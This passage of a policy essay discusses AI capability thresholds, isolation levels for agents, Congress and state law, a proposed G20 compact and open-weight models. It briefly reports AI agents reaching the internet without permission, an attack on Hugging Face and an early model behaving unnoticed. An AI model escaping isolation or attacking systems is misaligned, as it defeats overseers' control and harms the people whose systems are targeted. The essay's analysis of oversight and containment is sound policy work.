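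Test scores measure the relevant ability more directly, but can be too imprecise to settle cases near a threshold. Suppose stricter isolation begins when a model can solve half of a large class of hacking tasks, and a model solves 45 out of a sample of 100. Its true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 55%. If it still solved 45% in a larger sample, it would take about 380 tasks to bring the top of that range down to 50%. A developer that wants to avoid stricter isolation would say the model is below the threshold, while a cautious regulator would say it could still be above it. Who has the burden of proof may therefore matter more than the exact threshold.

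A rule based on observed behaviour would not require prediction. If an agent reached a forbidden network, its whole model family would move to a stricter isolation level, regardless of test scores.

| Measure | When the figure is available | What it misses | Most suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods; computing used by the working agent | Deciding which developers must register |
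| Perplexity | During and after pretraining | Abilities and habits from later training | Early warning that a stronger model is coming |
| Test scores | After each round of tests | Abilities that testers fail to draw out | Choosing an isolation level for a model |
| Observed behaviour | After the agent has acted | Anything that nobody detects | Tightening isolation at once |

A threshold based on an agent's behaviour would have applied to OpenAI by 26 May, when agents had reached the internet without permission, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It would also have covered the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, if anyone had noticed what it was doing. It would not work as the only threshold, because the first breach may be the serious one and a company could avoid the rule by not looking for breaches. But adding it to thresholds based on test scores would take little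 effort and would not require agreement about how to measure intelligence.

### The new Congress and the states

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for AI legislation. Stanton expects that the White House may respond coolly. Trump has said that AI companies should police themselves, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) summarises an administration proposal that would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state AI laws. If Congress overrode those laws without a federal substitute, Illinois's audit requirement could end before the first audit took place.

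Amodei has offered legislators five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace frontier development. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed. The first three would help isolation most, because they would require developers to give outsiders evidence they now share voluntarily. A company's support for rules it already follows deserves some suspicion, since such rules burden its rivals more. That is a reason for someone else to write the details, but it hardly justifies rejecting audits.

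### An agreement between countries

A national regulator cannot inspect a developer abroad, but that developer's agents can attack systems anywhere. Countries may also hesitate to burden their own companies if other countries do not burden theirs. An international agreement could address both problems and would be most valuable if it included the United States and China.

Thresholds based on compute are easier to put in a treaty than rules on isolation because compliance is easier to verify, although they are a weaker guide to what an agent can do. Inspectors can find a large data centre and estimate its computing power from its chips and electricity use. Isolation is harder to check because a company can change a network setting in minutes and change it back before inspectors arrive. Continuous checks from inside would work better, but they could expose trade secrets or model weights to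 a rival state.

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, which makes it a sensible place to start. But it works by consensus and its declarations do not bind its members, so a compact is more likely to contain principles than thresholds.

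Incident disclosure looks the most achievable of the four subjects, because governments can exchange warnings without first agreeing on how capable AI should become. Amodei says the White House has already taken steps to set up an incident hotline with China. With a shared definition of a control incident, governments could use such a hotline to warn everyone testing a particular model. AISI received no such warning in July.

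### Models with public weights

All these arrangements depend on somebody controlling the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, or monitor or stop the agents that other people run on them. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The gap to developers' unreleased models is presumably wider.

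A capability threshold can be applied to a developer only before it publishes the model. Under the select agent programme, a laboratory may send a listed pathogen only to another registered laboratory and needs approval for each transfer. An equally strict rule for AI would end public release of models above the threshold. Outside researchers would then lose access to models they can rerun and examine freely, which Wijk and colleagues could not do with OpenAI's encrypted research model. A US licence would also not bind a Chinese developer.

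An isolation standard should apply to whoever runs an agent as well as to whoever trained it, because a company that runs a coding agent can close its network connections and keep its logs whether the weights came from Anthropic or from a public website. Cloud hosts could require such measures from customers who rent enough chips to run the largest models. These measures would not contain an agent whose operator wants it to attack other people. Against that operator, the three-month gap mainly gives defenders time to repair their systems, since a standards committee would need much longer than that to finish a first draft.
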